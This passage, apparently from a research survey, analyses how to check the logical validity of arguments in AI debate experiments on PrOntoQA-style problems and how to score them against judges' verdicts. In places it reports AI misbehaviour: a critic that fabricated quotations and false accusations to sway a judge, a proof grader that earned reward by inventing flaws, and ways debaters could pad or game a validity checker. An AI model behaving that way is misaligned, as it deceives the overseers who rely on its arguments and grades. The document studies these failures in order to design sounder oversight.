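Debaters could get around the cited-premise check by citing the whole problem for every claim. Adding premises never makes a valid inference invalid, so this would turn the check back into a provability check. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) requires fewer than five citations per step. That limit would not be enough for Fae, because the whole proof uses only three premises and a debater could cite all three at every step.

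*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) has a better restriction. It defines a step's premises as a minimal set, meaning that the step can no longer be verified if any one of them is missing. Under this definition, a debater who cites the rules about rodents in a proof about cats has cited too many premises.

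### When one mistake leads to another

B's last line is invalid if a step's basis must itself be proved, but valid if the step only has to follow from its basis. B therefore has two errors under the first standard and one under the second. The same is true of A, whose conclusion rests on the invented rule.

Researchers differ on whether to count a step as wrong when it follows from an earlier mistake. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade every step of AI solutions to olympiad problems, and counted any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. They chose this rule because a competition solution must be entirely correct to receive full marks. The graders marked 780 of 1,860 steps incorrect, but this figure doesn't show how many separate mistakes the models made. Kamoi and colleagues instead judge the logic of each step independently.

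*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a mixed convention. After an error, a step counts as correct if it only restates things, but incorrect if it uses the error to advance the reasoning. Such an incorrect step is usually assigned the same error type as the original error. B's last line would count as incorrect under this convention.

The PrOntoQA algorithm never adds an unproved claim to the set, so later lines cannot rely on it. Those lines can still pass if they follow from the problem in another way. This is why A's conclusion passes despite the invented rule, but B's fails after the converse error.

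The convention also affects how good an error detector appears. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, propose judging each claim only from claims already found sound. One of their synthetic proofs uses a rule that isn't on the list and then applies a genuine rule to the result. A method that judged each claim from all the earlier ones accepted the second step, whereas theirs rejected both. With GPT-4o-mini judging what follows from what, their method scored 90% on these synthetic proofs and the other method 49%. (The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps.)

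But inherited errors count as errors in the answer key for those proofs, so part of the gap comes from that definition. The gap was much smaller on two existing benchmarks, where inherited errors are fewer and the annotators did not always mark them, at 64% against 60% on one and 71% against 70% on the other.

For debates, it seems best to distinguish the two kinds of error, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. They call a mistake in the step itself a native error, and a valid step with a faulty premise an accumulation error. "Fae is a rodent" is a native error, and "Fae is herbivorous" is an accumulation error. A good rebuttal has to attack the native error. The number of accumulation errors partly depends on how long the debater keeps arguing after the mistake.

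A program can trace accumulation errors by following the links between claims, but language models often miss them. GPT-4o identified only 13% of accumulation errors in incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems when it was given the full solution so far. This rose to 45% when it first identified each step's premises and then checked the step against only those.

### Circular arguments and contradictions

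Every statement follows from itself, so a checker that tests only inference would accept "Fae is herbivorous, therefore Fae is herbivorous". *When the Chain Breaks* therefore tells its model that a step cannot be its own premise, and Mukherjee and colleagues allow only earlier steps as premises. Allowing only earlier steps prevents loops, but it is too strict for debate, where speakers often give the reason after the claim ("Fae is not herbivorous, because Fae is a carnivore and no carnivore is"). A debate checker should instead represent the links between claims as a graph, reject any loop, and check each claim after the claims it depends on.

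Repetition across turns is harder to deal with. Suppose a debater asserts in the first round that Fae is a rodent, and says in the second, "As I have established, Fae is a rodent." The citations don't form a loop, because the second statement cites the first and the first cites nothing. The second statement is valid if steps only have to follow from their basis, but both statements fail if the basis has to be proved. *LogicTrack* checks that the statements a step starts from come from the premises and not from the question, which prevents the related trick of assuming the answer.

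Some valid steps add nothing to an argument. "Fae is either herbivorous or not" follows from any premises, and a debater could add such lines to a speech to lower its share of invalid steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses a solver to detect steps that follow from the background constraints alone, and measures whether a step adds anything to those already accepted.

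A checker that looks at one step at a time can miss contradictions between steps. In an example from *SymStep* (2026), the solution to a puzzle about three people's jobs correctly deduces that Adam is the engineer and Chris the teacher, then swaps their jobs in the final answer. To catch such errors, *SymStep* tests each new deduction against all those it has already accepted.

In a debate, the checker should compare a claim only with earlier claims by the same speaker, since the two sides are supposed to contradict each other. It should also let a debater withdraw a claim, because conceding a point is not an inconsistency. If the premises are consistent, they can't prove both a claim and its negation, so the provability check will always flag at least one of two contradictory claims. A check that only requires each step to follow from the premises it cites could pass both.

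### Steps that a reader would fill in

Most readers would accept the argument "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal". A strict cited-premise check rejects it because the debater left out two rules, "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is a mammal". A checker that fails every argument with an unstated rule will fail most ordinary speech. The provability check, by contrast, puts no limit on what a debater may skip, so it would accept "Fae is not herbivorous" as a complete speech.

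One compromise is to let the checker add a limited number of genuine premises to the debater's reasons, as long as the step doesn't follow from the added premises alone. This last condition applies Mukherjee and colleagues' requirement that a step's premises form a minimal set.

For "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal", the checker adds the two missing rules. These rules prove nothing about Fae without the debater's reason, so the step passes with a gap of two. For A's conclusion, the checker first discards the invented rule, which leaves "Fae is a mammal" as A's only reason. The step fails because the premises prove the conclusion without that reason. B's inference that Fae is a rodent also fails, because no added premise can justify a claim that the problem rules out.

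Logic doesn't determine how large a gap to allow. A gap of two missing rules is small in a ten-step proof, but in "Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous" it skips all the reasoning between the premise and the conclusion. Experimenters should probably report results for several limits on gap size and ask people which gaps they would accept.

### Richer rules and general solvers

PrOntoQA's two rules are too weak to derive some simple rebuttals. A could answer B by saying "Fae is not a rodent", which follows from the premises. But no premise has "not a rodent" as its conclusion, so the algorithm would label this rebuttal invalid. Adding the contrapositive of each "every" premise would fix this. For example, "every rodent is herbivorous" would also give "anything not herbivorous is not a rodent". Other forms of argument need larger changes.

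When a rule's condition contains "and", the backward search has to prove every part of the condition but otherwise works as before. An "or" may require it to consider cases. For example, if Fae is a cat or a dog, and both are carnivores, then Fae is a carnivore, even though we can't tell from the problem which animal Fae is.

Proof by contradiction requires temporary assumptions. A debater might say, "Suppose Fae were a rodent. Then Fae would be herbivorous, but Fae is not." The checker must not treat the supposition as the debater's belief, and it must track which lines depend on it. Debaters will probably argue this way often, since it is a natural way to attack an opponent's claim.

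Chen and colleagues work with ProverQA, a synthetic dataset whose problems use "and", "or", "not", "if", "either but not both", "every" and "some". For each step, their model writes an identifier, the premises and earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion in formal language and the rule it applied. A program then turns each step into a separate problem for a general solver such as Z3 or Prover9. This is a cited-premise check for a much richer logic. The solver does not measure how many steps a person would need to reach the conclusion, so the only way to limit the gaps between steps is to restrict what each step may cite.

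Richer problems also risk having inconsistent premises, from which every conclusion follows. Chen and colleagues print a ProverQA problem in which Paola either is skilled in mathematics or has practical skills, but not both. Other premises prove that she has practical skills, so she is not skilled in mathematics. But another sentence describes her as either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, and adds that "surprisingly, she is actually both". Taken literally, the premises contradict each other, so a solver would accept any claim either debater made. *LogicTrack* checks that the statements behind each step can all be true together, and a debate checker should check the whole problem in the same way before the debate begins.

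A general solver can also distinguish claims that the premises refute from claims they leave open, as *VeriCoT* does. The Fae premises contradict "Fae is a rodent" and leave "no mammal is herbivorous" open. The PrOntoQA algorithm labels both claims invalid.

In some datasets, including ProverQA, "uncertain" can be the right answer. A debater defending it cannot give a step-by-step proof, because neither the claim nor its negation can be proved. The debater can instead describe two situations that satisfy all the premises, with the disputed claim true in one and false in the other. To show that "no mammal is herbivorous" is uncertain, one situation could contain only Fae and the other could add a rodent. The checker only has to test each situation against the premises. Chen and colleagues left the "uncertain" problems out of their experiments, so their results don't show how well a step format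 would work on them.

### How much computation it takes

For PrOntoQA problems, checking whether a claim follows takes negligible computation. At each stage of the backward search, the program scans the premises and proved claims for a matching rule. With m statements to scan and a chain of d rules, the search takes roughly d × m comparisons. Checking a claim at the far end of a 64-rule chain, with 200 statements to scan, takes about 13,000 comparisons.

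The simple search can become slow if categories branch and rejoin. If every category has two possible sources at each of d levels, a failed search may try 2^d routes. The search may also never finish if two rules form a circle, such as "every f is g" and "every g is f". PrOntoQA avoids both problems because its categories form a single chain. Elsewhere, the program can remember which claims it has already tried to prove. If it also indexes the rules by conclusion, the time per claim grows in proportion to the number of rules.

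An even simpler method is to work forwards once from the facts. Starting from "Fae is a cat" and applying every rule until nothing new appears gives four statements: Fae is a cat, a carnivore, a mammal and not herbivorous. Checking whether any claim about Fae is provable then only requires looking it up in this list. The method also works when rules have "and" in their conditions, and the time it takes still grows in proportion to the total length of the rules.

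Statements containing "or" can make the problem much harder, because each undecided fact may double the number of cases, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. For first-order logic in general, no program can always decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so a solver needs a time limit. *LogicTrack* gives partial credit for undecided steps because a step the solver can't decide may still be correct. This is reasonable when the solver runs out of time, but it would be too generous to A's invented rule, because a solver can quickly establish that the rule doesn't follow from the premises.

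## Scoring whole arguments against the judge's verdict

The checker labels individual lines, but the judge chooses between debaters. To compare the checker's labels with the judge's verdict, an experimenter needs to score everything each debater said, except for withdrawn claims. The main options are to measure the share of valid steps, find the position of the first error, check whether an unbroken path leads to the conclusion, or check whether every step is valid. These scores can disagree about which of two speeches is better.

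### Four scores for the same speeches

In the debate about Fae, A relied on an invented rule that no mammal is herbivorous, and B wrongly inferred that Fae is a rodent from the facts that Fae is a mammal and all rodents are mammals. The table below does not count the line "Fae is a mammal" as an error, because it follows from the problem even though neither debater supports it.

| Score | A (correct answer) | B (wrong answer) |
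|---|---|---|
| Lines with no mistake of their own | 2 of 3 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Lines that neither contain nor inherit a mistake | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Position of the first error | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Unbroken path to the debater's conclusion | No | No |
| Fully valid | No | No |

B has the higher share of valid lines under both ways of counting, mainly because B quotes two rules correctly. Without those quotations, each debater has one original mistake in three claims. The share also doesn't measure how much damage a mistake does. A twenty-step proof with one converse error in the middle scores 95% but fails to prove its conclusion.

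*ARCHER* (2026), a paper on training small models to reason with tools, measures how far an argument gets before its first error by dividing the first faulty step's position by the total number of steps. A higher value means the reasoning stayed correct for longer. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, also looks only for the earliest error, because it is debatable whether steps that build on a mistake are correct.

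But the earliest error may be trivial. For this reason, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate entire proofs and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. In a debate, the position of the first error also depends on the order in which a debater states the argument. If B had stated the conclusion before the reasons, the first faulty line would have been line 1, although the argument would have been the same.

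A path is a chain of valid steps from the premises to the conclusion. Whether one exists doesn't depend on padding or the order of the steps. An argument can lack a path even if every line passes, for example because it stops early or leaves out a case. Pandit and colleagues told their graders to count a missing case as an error in its own right. To be fully valid, an argument must have a path and contain no errors elsewhere.

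### What PrOntoQA counts as a correct proof

Saparov and He count a proof as correct if it contains a path from the premises to the conclusion. They measure proof accuracy in four ways, which differ in the steps they allow on that path. The strictest allows only canonical steps, which are strictly valid, atomic and not misleading.

| Measure | Steps allowed on the path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Canonical steps | "Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous." |
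| "Skip" | Also correct steps that leave something out | The same proof without "Cats are carnivores" |
| Broad | Canonical steps and steps that merge general rules | "Fae is a cat. No cat is herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous." |
| Valid | Any strictly or broadly valid step | A proof that leaves something out in one place and merges rules in another |

A's speech fails the strict measure because A never states that Fae is a carnivore. It passes the "skip" measure because the program treats the missing steps of the genuine proof as skipped.

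Saparov and He note that a proof they count as correct may still contain invalid steps off the path. This makes sense for testing whether a model can reach a proof, but a debate judge hears the whole speech. Suppose A gave the correct two-step proof and then added, "Besides, no mammal is herbivorous." The speech would pass all four measures, even though the invented rule might have persuaded the judge. It would fail under full validity, but that means rejecting a good proof for a careless aside. Reporting both results seems sensible.

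Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, make this distinction in a classification of models' reasoning. A theorem prover first labels each step as provable, refutable or undecided from the premises. The program then collects the provable steps, leaving out any that follow from those already collected, and tests whether the collection alone settles the question. This gives six classes:

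| Class | Answer | Steps | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Correct | All correct | Yes |
| T2 | Correct | Some wrong | Yes |
| T3 | Correct | All correct | No |
| T4 | Correct | Some wrong | No |
| F1 | Wrong | All correct | Not used |
| F2 | Wrong | Some wrong | Not used |

To test the classifier, Zheng and colleagues took 200 correct proofs from the PrOntoQA-OOD dataset and damaged 150 of them to produce equal numbers of T1 to T4. The program classified 198 correctly.

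To use this method on debates, an experimenter has to keep the debater's final line out of the collection. A's conclusion is provable from the problem, so including it would be enough to put A in T2. Without it, the collection contains only "Fae is a mammal", and A belongs in T4. A's speech with the correct proof and the careless aside would be in T2. The experimenter should also ignore Zheng and colleagues' proposed ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one, because verdict accuracy already measures whether the winner's answer is correct.

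### Scoring rebuttals

The objection "Your third step does not follow" is also a claim that is either true or false. A checker that has already labelled the opponent's steps can compare the objection with its label for that step.

A scoring method that leaves out rebuttals would miss many fabrications. In one of the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. The critic learned to make up quotations from the solution and to falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question, and these false claims easily swayed the judge.

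The program first has to decide what an objection means. "That does not follow" most naturally means that the step fails the cited-premise check. "That is false" means that the problem proves the opposite, and "you have not shown that" means that the claim rests on something unproved. With these readings, the checker can label the following objections:

| Objection | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
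| B: "The problem never says that no mammal is herbivorous." | True | The rule matches no premise |
| A: "It does not follow that Fae is a rodent." | True | B made a converse error |
| A: "Your last step does not follow." | False | It follows from B's earlier lines, one of which is wrong |
| A: "You said that every mammal is a rodent." | False | B quoted the rule correctly and then misused it |

Attacking B's last step is an easy mistake because the false answer appears there. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a paper on locating errors in models' reasoning, gives credit only for naming the first faulty step, because a failure may become visible only after the step that caused it. It also reports accuracy on sound and flawed reasoning separately. Debate experiments need to do the same, because when an argument is fully valid, any claim that one of its steps does not follow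 is false.

A true objection can also be unimportant. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires an objection to quote the exact text, explain why the inference fails and show how the failure defeats a conclusion the solution needs. Errors in optional commentary don't count. A program can test importance by deleting the faulty line and checking whether a valid path to the conclusion remains. If A had given the correct proof and added the invented rule as an aside, B's objection to the rule would be true, but the proof would still be valid.

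*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a critique as a claim of error with a witness, meaning evidence that someone can check by reading only a short part of the answer. The verifier upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. For a bad inference, a witness can be a situation in which the reasons are true and the conclusion is false. A could ask the judge to imagine that every rodent is a mammal and that Fae is a mammal but not a rodent. The checker can find such a situation by itself, but a weak judge may need to hear it.

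Scoring objections separately from verdicts can reveal differences that verdicts alone do not show. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs and realised that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. They therefore added a reward for reporting real flaws. The average quality of the model's criticism, as scored by another model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its grades became no more accurate.

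Kong and colleagues found a similar gap when they had models judge 888 proofs. Accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the models' explanations also had to agree with the experts'. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored 76.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 74.1 on a measure that balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. When explanations also counted, GPT-5.5 scored 64.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 65.1.

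Even a true and important objection does not establish the objector's answer. B is right that A invented a rule, but Fae is still not herbivorous. A false objection should therefore count against full validity, but a debater who makes a true one should still have to give the steps that lead to their own answer.

### Why a wrong answer has no fully valid argument

A debater with the wrong answer can't give a fully valid argument for it if the premises are consistent and entail the correct answer, and the permitted inferences are sound. They can still quote accurately, make true objections and reason well for several steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes soundness as the property that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

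Let Γ be the premises, c the correct answer and w the wrong answer, where c and w cannot both be true.

1. Γ is consistent, so there is at least one situation in which every premise is true. Pick one.
2. Suppose that a debater has a fully valid argument for w. Put its lines in an order in which each comes after the lines it relies on. This is possible because the checker rejects circular arguments.
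3. Each line is either a premise or follows by a sound inference from premises and earlier lines. Going through them in order, every line must be true in the chosen situation.
4. The argument reaches w, so w is true in that situation.
5. Γ entails c, so c is true in that situation too. But c and w cannot both be true, so the supposed argument cannot exist.

(If a debater supposes something for the sake of argument, the lines that depend on it count as "if" statements. Objections about the opponent's wording play no part in the proof.)

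The third step requires proof of the debater's reasons, since otherwise B could assert that Fae is a rodent and argue from there.

It follows that every wrong verdict is an invalid win. A checker can still show where the winner's argument failed, but we already know that it failed somewhere. We only learn whether the winner's argument is fully valid from the checker when the verdict is correct.

The result does not carry over to questions whose answer is "unknown". *ProofWriter* (2020), another synthetic dataset, has a version in which each statement is true, false or unknown. If "unknown" is correct, the debater defending it must offer two contrasting situations instead of a line-by-line proof. A checker without a rule for such arguments would count every debate on these questions as an invalid win. Zheng and colleagues left these questions out to avoid the problem.

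Parser errors matter because the proof uses the parser's formulas, while the judge reads the original words. If the parser misread the premise "Every rodent is a mammal" as "Every mammal is a rodent", B's whole speech would pass. Zheng and colleagues guard against some of these errors by translating again, up to three attempts, when the prover's answer disagrees with the answer key.

An experimenter can also use arguments for wrong answers to test the checker. If it labels one fully valid, the cause must be a mistranslated problem, a misread conclusion, or a fault in the checker. This test cannot detect the silent repairs that are most likely to matter, because no proof of the wrong answer exists for a misread line in the middle of a speech to complete. Such a misreading can complete a proof of the right answer, as when a rewriter changes A's "mammal" to "carnivore". Silent repairs can therefore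 inflate the number of fully valid arguments on the correct side only.

### Reading a table of 200 debates

In a hypothetical experiment with 200 debates, the debater with the correct answer gives a fully valid argument in 130 debates and wins 120 of them. In the other 70, the same debater gives an argument that is not fully valid and wins 40.

| Correct side's argument | Correct side wins | Wrong side wins | Total |
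|---|---|---|---|
| Fully valid | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Not fully valid | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

An experimenter can calculate several percentages from these four numbers, each with a different use:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge right? | 160/200 | 80% |
| How often does the correct side argue validly? | 130/200 | 65% |
| How often does a fully valid argument win? | 120/200 | 60% |
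| How often does an invalid argument win? | 80/200 | 40% |
| How many correct verdicts reward an invalid argument? | 40/160 | 25% |
| How often is the judge right when a valid argument is present? | 120/130 | 92% |
| How often is the judge right when none is present? | 40/70 | 57% |

Verdict accuracy is 80%, but the judge chooses a fully valid argument in only 60% of debates. A quarter (25%) of the winning speeches from correct verdicts are flawed, which matters to anyone who plans to collect those speeches as examples of good reasoning. The 65% figure describes the debaters, and the last two rows describe how the judge did with the arguments they provided.

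The 57% figure may be no better than guessing, since it comes from only 70 debates and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 68%. The interval for the 92% figure runs from about 86% to 96%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is probably real. But it doesn't prove that valid arguments caused the better verdicts, because an easy problem may help both the debaters argue validly and the judge find the answer alone. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having debaters argue the same problem several times and comparing the judge's verdicts on valid and invalid speeches for that problem.

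Verdict accuracy is a weighted average of the judge's accuracy with and without a valid argument:

0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.80

Many other combinations also give 80% accuracy. Suppose that under a different protocol the correct side argues validly in only 60 of 200 debates, and wins 48 of those and 112 of the other 140. The judge is again right in 160 debates, and is right 80% of the time whether or not the correct side argues validly. But a fully valid argument wins in only 24% of all debates, and in 70% of the debates the judge gets right, the winning argument is invalid.

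Kenton and colleagues measure their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of a table comparing the judge's verdicts with the correctness of the answers. The same formula can measure how closely correct verdicts go together with valid arguments. For the original 200 debates, it gives

(120 × 30 − 10 × 40) / √(130 × 70 × 160 × 40) ≈ 0.42

It gives exactly 0 for the other protocol. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to validity may be solving the problems on its own, which works only while the problems are easy enough. Debate is supposed to help with questions the judge can't answer alone, so the original protocol looks more promising, although both have the same verdict accuracy.

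### Choosing between two flawed arguments

When an invalid argument wins, the judge is not always at fault. In 70 of the 200 debates, neither side offered a fully valid argument, but the judge still had to choose. Picking the less flawed argument would be reasonable.

The table largely supports this defence. In 70 of the 80 invalid wins, the judge had no valid argument to choose. In the other 10, the judge chose an invalid argument over a valid one. The 40% invalid-win rate is therefore mostly a result of the debaters' arguments, and treating it as the judge's error rate would be unfair. A fairer error rate is 10 out of the 130 debates with at least one valid argument, or about 8%.

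Deciding which argument is less flawed is harder. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) separates critical errors (false statements or clear fallacies) from justification gaps, and notes that a minor gap may just be concise writing. Shao and colleagues give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Grades like these would help a judge choose between a proof with a missing step and a proof with a fallacy. They don't help much with Fae, because A relies on an invented rule and B on a converse error, both fatal.

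Replacing "mammal" with "carnivore" would fix A's argument, and no such change would fix B's. This is because A has the right answer, so there is a proof to repair the argument towards. A judge would have to solve the problem first to tell which argument was repairable, so the judge can't use repairability as a reason to prefer A's argument.

To test whether judges choose sensibly in these 70 debates, an experimenter should therefore grade each side's flaws without using the answer key, for example by the number and kind of original mistakes. If judges usually pick the side with the better grade but are right only 57% of the time, the better of two flawed arguments is a poor guide to the truth.

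Finding the flaws may not help the judge much. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a judge must rule on the final answer, that answer could be right even if the reasoning contains a mistake. The judge may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than finding a single bad step. A judge who finds the flaws in both A and B has only the six premises and the original question to work from.

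## Whether correct answers rest on valid reasoning

The 200 debates above are hypothetical, so they can't show how often a debater actually wins a correct verdict with a flawed argument. Most real measurements come from models that answer logic questions with no opponent and no judge. Invalid steps are probably more common in debates, because one side always has to defend a wrong answer and no fully valid argument for that answer exists.

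### PrOntoQA in 2022

When Saparov and He introduced PrOntoQA, they ran 48 experiments of 400 problems each on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of several sizes. They varied the number of proof steps (one, three or five), the kind of category names, and whether the rules appeared in the order the proof needs them or in reverse. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance, so most of the findings are about that model.

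On five-step problems with invented names, the paper reports that 93.2% of the model's lines were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, so there must be an error somewhere. The paper also gives 93.2% as the share of canonical lines, which would leave no room for misleading ones. It is safer to say that more than nine in ten lines were valid and about one in twenty was invalid.

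A model can write mostly valid lines and still fail on a large share of its proofs. The full proof of a five-step problem has eleven lines: the starting fact, then a rule and a conclusion for each step. If each line independently had a 5.9% chance of being invalid, only 0.941^11, or about 51%, of such proofs would have no invalid lines. In practice, one invalid line tends to lead to another, so errors cluster and the true share may be higher. When the rules appeared in reverse order, only 54.5% of the model's proofs passed even the most permissive of the four proof measures.

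Saparov and He examined whether correct answers imply correct reasoning. Across 48 experiments, answer accuracy correlated poorly with the strict proof measure and most closely with the permissive one. They concluded that answer accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning ability.

The correlation between answer accuracy and the rate of valid proofs is weaker evidence that correct answers rest on valid reasoning than it looks, because two quantities can be perfectly correlated and still differ widely. Suppose a model finds a valid proof for a share q of the problems and guesses between two possible answers on the rest. Its answer accuracy is then q + (1 − q)/2, which rises linearly with q. At q = 50%, the model answers 75% of the questions correctly, and a third of those correct answers are guesses.

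Most of the largest model's failures began with a valid but misleading step. It could usually apply a rule correctly, but when several rules applied, it often chose one that led away from the answer. Smaller models' first mistake was more often an invalid step or a skipped one. The largest model sometimes returned to the proof, though this became less likely the longer it had been away from it.

Two attempts to fix the planning problem made no significant difference. In one, Saparov and He sampled 40 answers to each question and kept the line of reasoning with the highest total probability, and 56% of the proofs were valid on 100 problems. In the other, the worked examples in the prompt showed a search that takes wrong turns and backtracks, and 55% of the proofs were valid.

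The first attempt failed partly because the model assigned some wrong proofs a higher probability than correct ones. One problem asks whether Polly is angry. Polly turns out to be a yumpus, so the rule "Each yumpus is angry" answers the question. In one wrong answer, instead of applying this rule, the model placed Polly in three more categories and invented the rule "Rompuses are not angry". It assigned each word or word fragment an average probability of about 98% in this answer and 95% in a correct proof. Debater A also relies on an invented rule in the case of Fae, but here nobody had asked the model to persuade a judge.

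### Newer models

By 2025, the strongest models were answering almost every PrOntoQA question correctly, so answer accuracy could no longer distinguish them. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) also had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each step followed from the facts and earlier results it used. This is a cited-premise check done by a model instead of a program. They then counted the solutions in which every step was valid, and the solutions that used every conclusion again later.

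The table gives their results for models given a few worked examples and for a small Llama model they trained on proofs written in English. FLD, another synthetic dataset, has proofs of up to 19 steps.

| Model | Correct answers, PrOntoQA | Correct answers, FLD | Every step valid | Every step used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 58.3% | 7.6% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 77.3% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
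| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | 41.0% | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on proofs | 99.6% | 67.5% | 40.9% | 8.5% |

The 7.6% step score covers four datasets of very different difficulty, so subtracting it from the 99.0% accuracy on PrOntoQA does not show that GPT-4o reasons invalidly on 91% of PrOntoQA problems. But GPT-4o answered more than half the questions correctly on every dataset, so a large share of its correct answers probably came with at least one step that the grader rejected.

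Grading errors are unlikely to explain such low scores. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 steps by hand and found that GPT-4.1-mini had graded more than 98% of them correctly. Even if it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, a flawless twenty-step solution would still pass about two-thirds of the time.

The strictness of the check probably matters more. A step fails if the model doesn't cite a rule it relied on. Some rejected steps must have failed for this reason, and the percentages don't separate them from real fallacies.

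The trained Llama model got every step right three times as often as DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 answered more FLD questions correctly. Ranking the two models by their answers would therefore give a different order from ranking them by their reasoning. Over 90% of the trained model's solutions also contained a step that it never used.

Zheng and colleagues ran their theorem-prover method on a larger scale, checking ten models' responses to 1,083 problems from three datasets, or 10,830 responses in total. The method checks provability, so it is more lenient than the test Zhou and colleagues used. Reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 in particular, wrote more coherent arguments than general-purpose models with similar answer accuracy.

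In one example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both gave the right answer to a ProofWriter problem, but only GPT-4o's proof was valid. GPT-3.5 made two claims that the premises don't support and one that they contradict, and its steps together did not establish the answer.

Their PrOntoQA-OOD problems are an extreme case, because the correct answer is always "True". A model that answered "True" every time would score 100% without reading the problems, so only its steps can show whether it reasoned.

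Zheng and colleagues also show how much the choice of grader matters. On a hand-labelled sample of PrOntoQA-OOD responses, their system had a macro-F1 score of 94%. GPT-4o scored 48% when they only asked it to label the steps, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 61%. The models often rejected correct steps that left part of the inference unstated.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had a different task from the one on which Zhou and colleagues report 98% accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini, so the results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a conclusion followed from a few extracted premises, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had to label every step of a whole response as true, false or unknown. They were also scored by macro-F1, in which mistakes on rare labels count heavily. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methodological guide, recommends mechanical checking wherever possible and treats grading against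 a rubric as weaker evidence. That seems right, because a model's reliability as a grader depends heavily on what it has to grade.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid the translation problem by having 24 models write their proofs in a formal language. The models' scores on these proofs vary widely, even among models that score similarly on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems scored by final answer. GPT-4.1 gets 87.6% on MATH 500 but 35% on a task of writing proofs in simple propositional logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 91% and 94% on the same two tests, and DeepSeek 3.1 gets 91.5% and 49%.

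This spread may partly reflect how well each model handles an unfamiliar notation, so the study's checker tolerates small errors of form and looks for the first substantive error. The researchers conclude that the best models often plan the proof well but carry it out unreliably. InstructGPT had the opposite problem in 2022, when most of its steps were valid but it planned poorly. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but today's debaters may make different mistakes from the models in the original PrOntoQA study.

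Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when they see it in isolation. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because if the two debaters are copies of one model, the opponent may recognise a bad step that the speaker missed, provided it looks at that step separately.

Most of the models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, which probably make fewer invalid steps. Answer accuracy on PrOntoQA can't show this because it is already close to the maximum.

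### Judged debates on PrOntoQA

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues ran debates and consultancies on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including PrOntoQA. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. Kenton and colleagues show the judges' accuracy on PrOntoQA in a bar chart without printing the numbers, and discuss the results together with those for four other tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see.

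On these five tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with a debate. If a judge does about as well without hearing the arguments, its correct verdicts are poor evidence that the arguments were good.

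PrOntoQA's question format makes this problem worse. Because one of the two answers is the correct chain of reasoning, the judge sees a complete valid proof before the debate begins. In the Fae problem, the negated chain would open with "Fae is not a cat", which contradicts the first premise. A judge could reject that answer after reading its first sentence, without following any inferences, and the debater on the correct side only has to repeat the proof.

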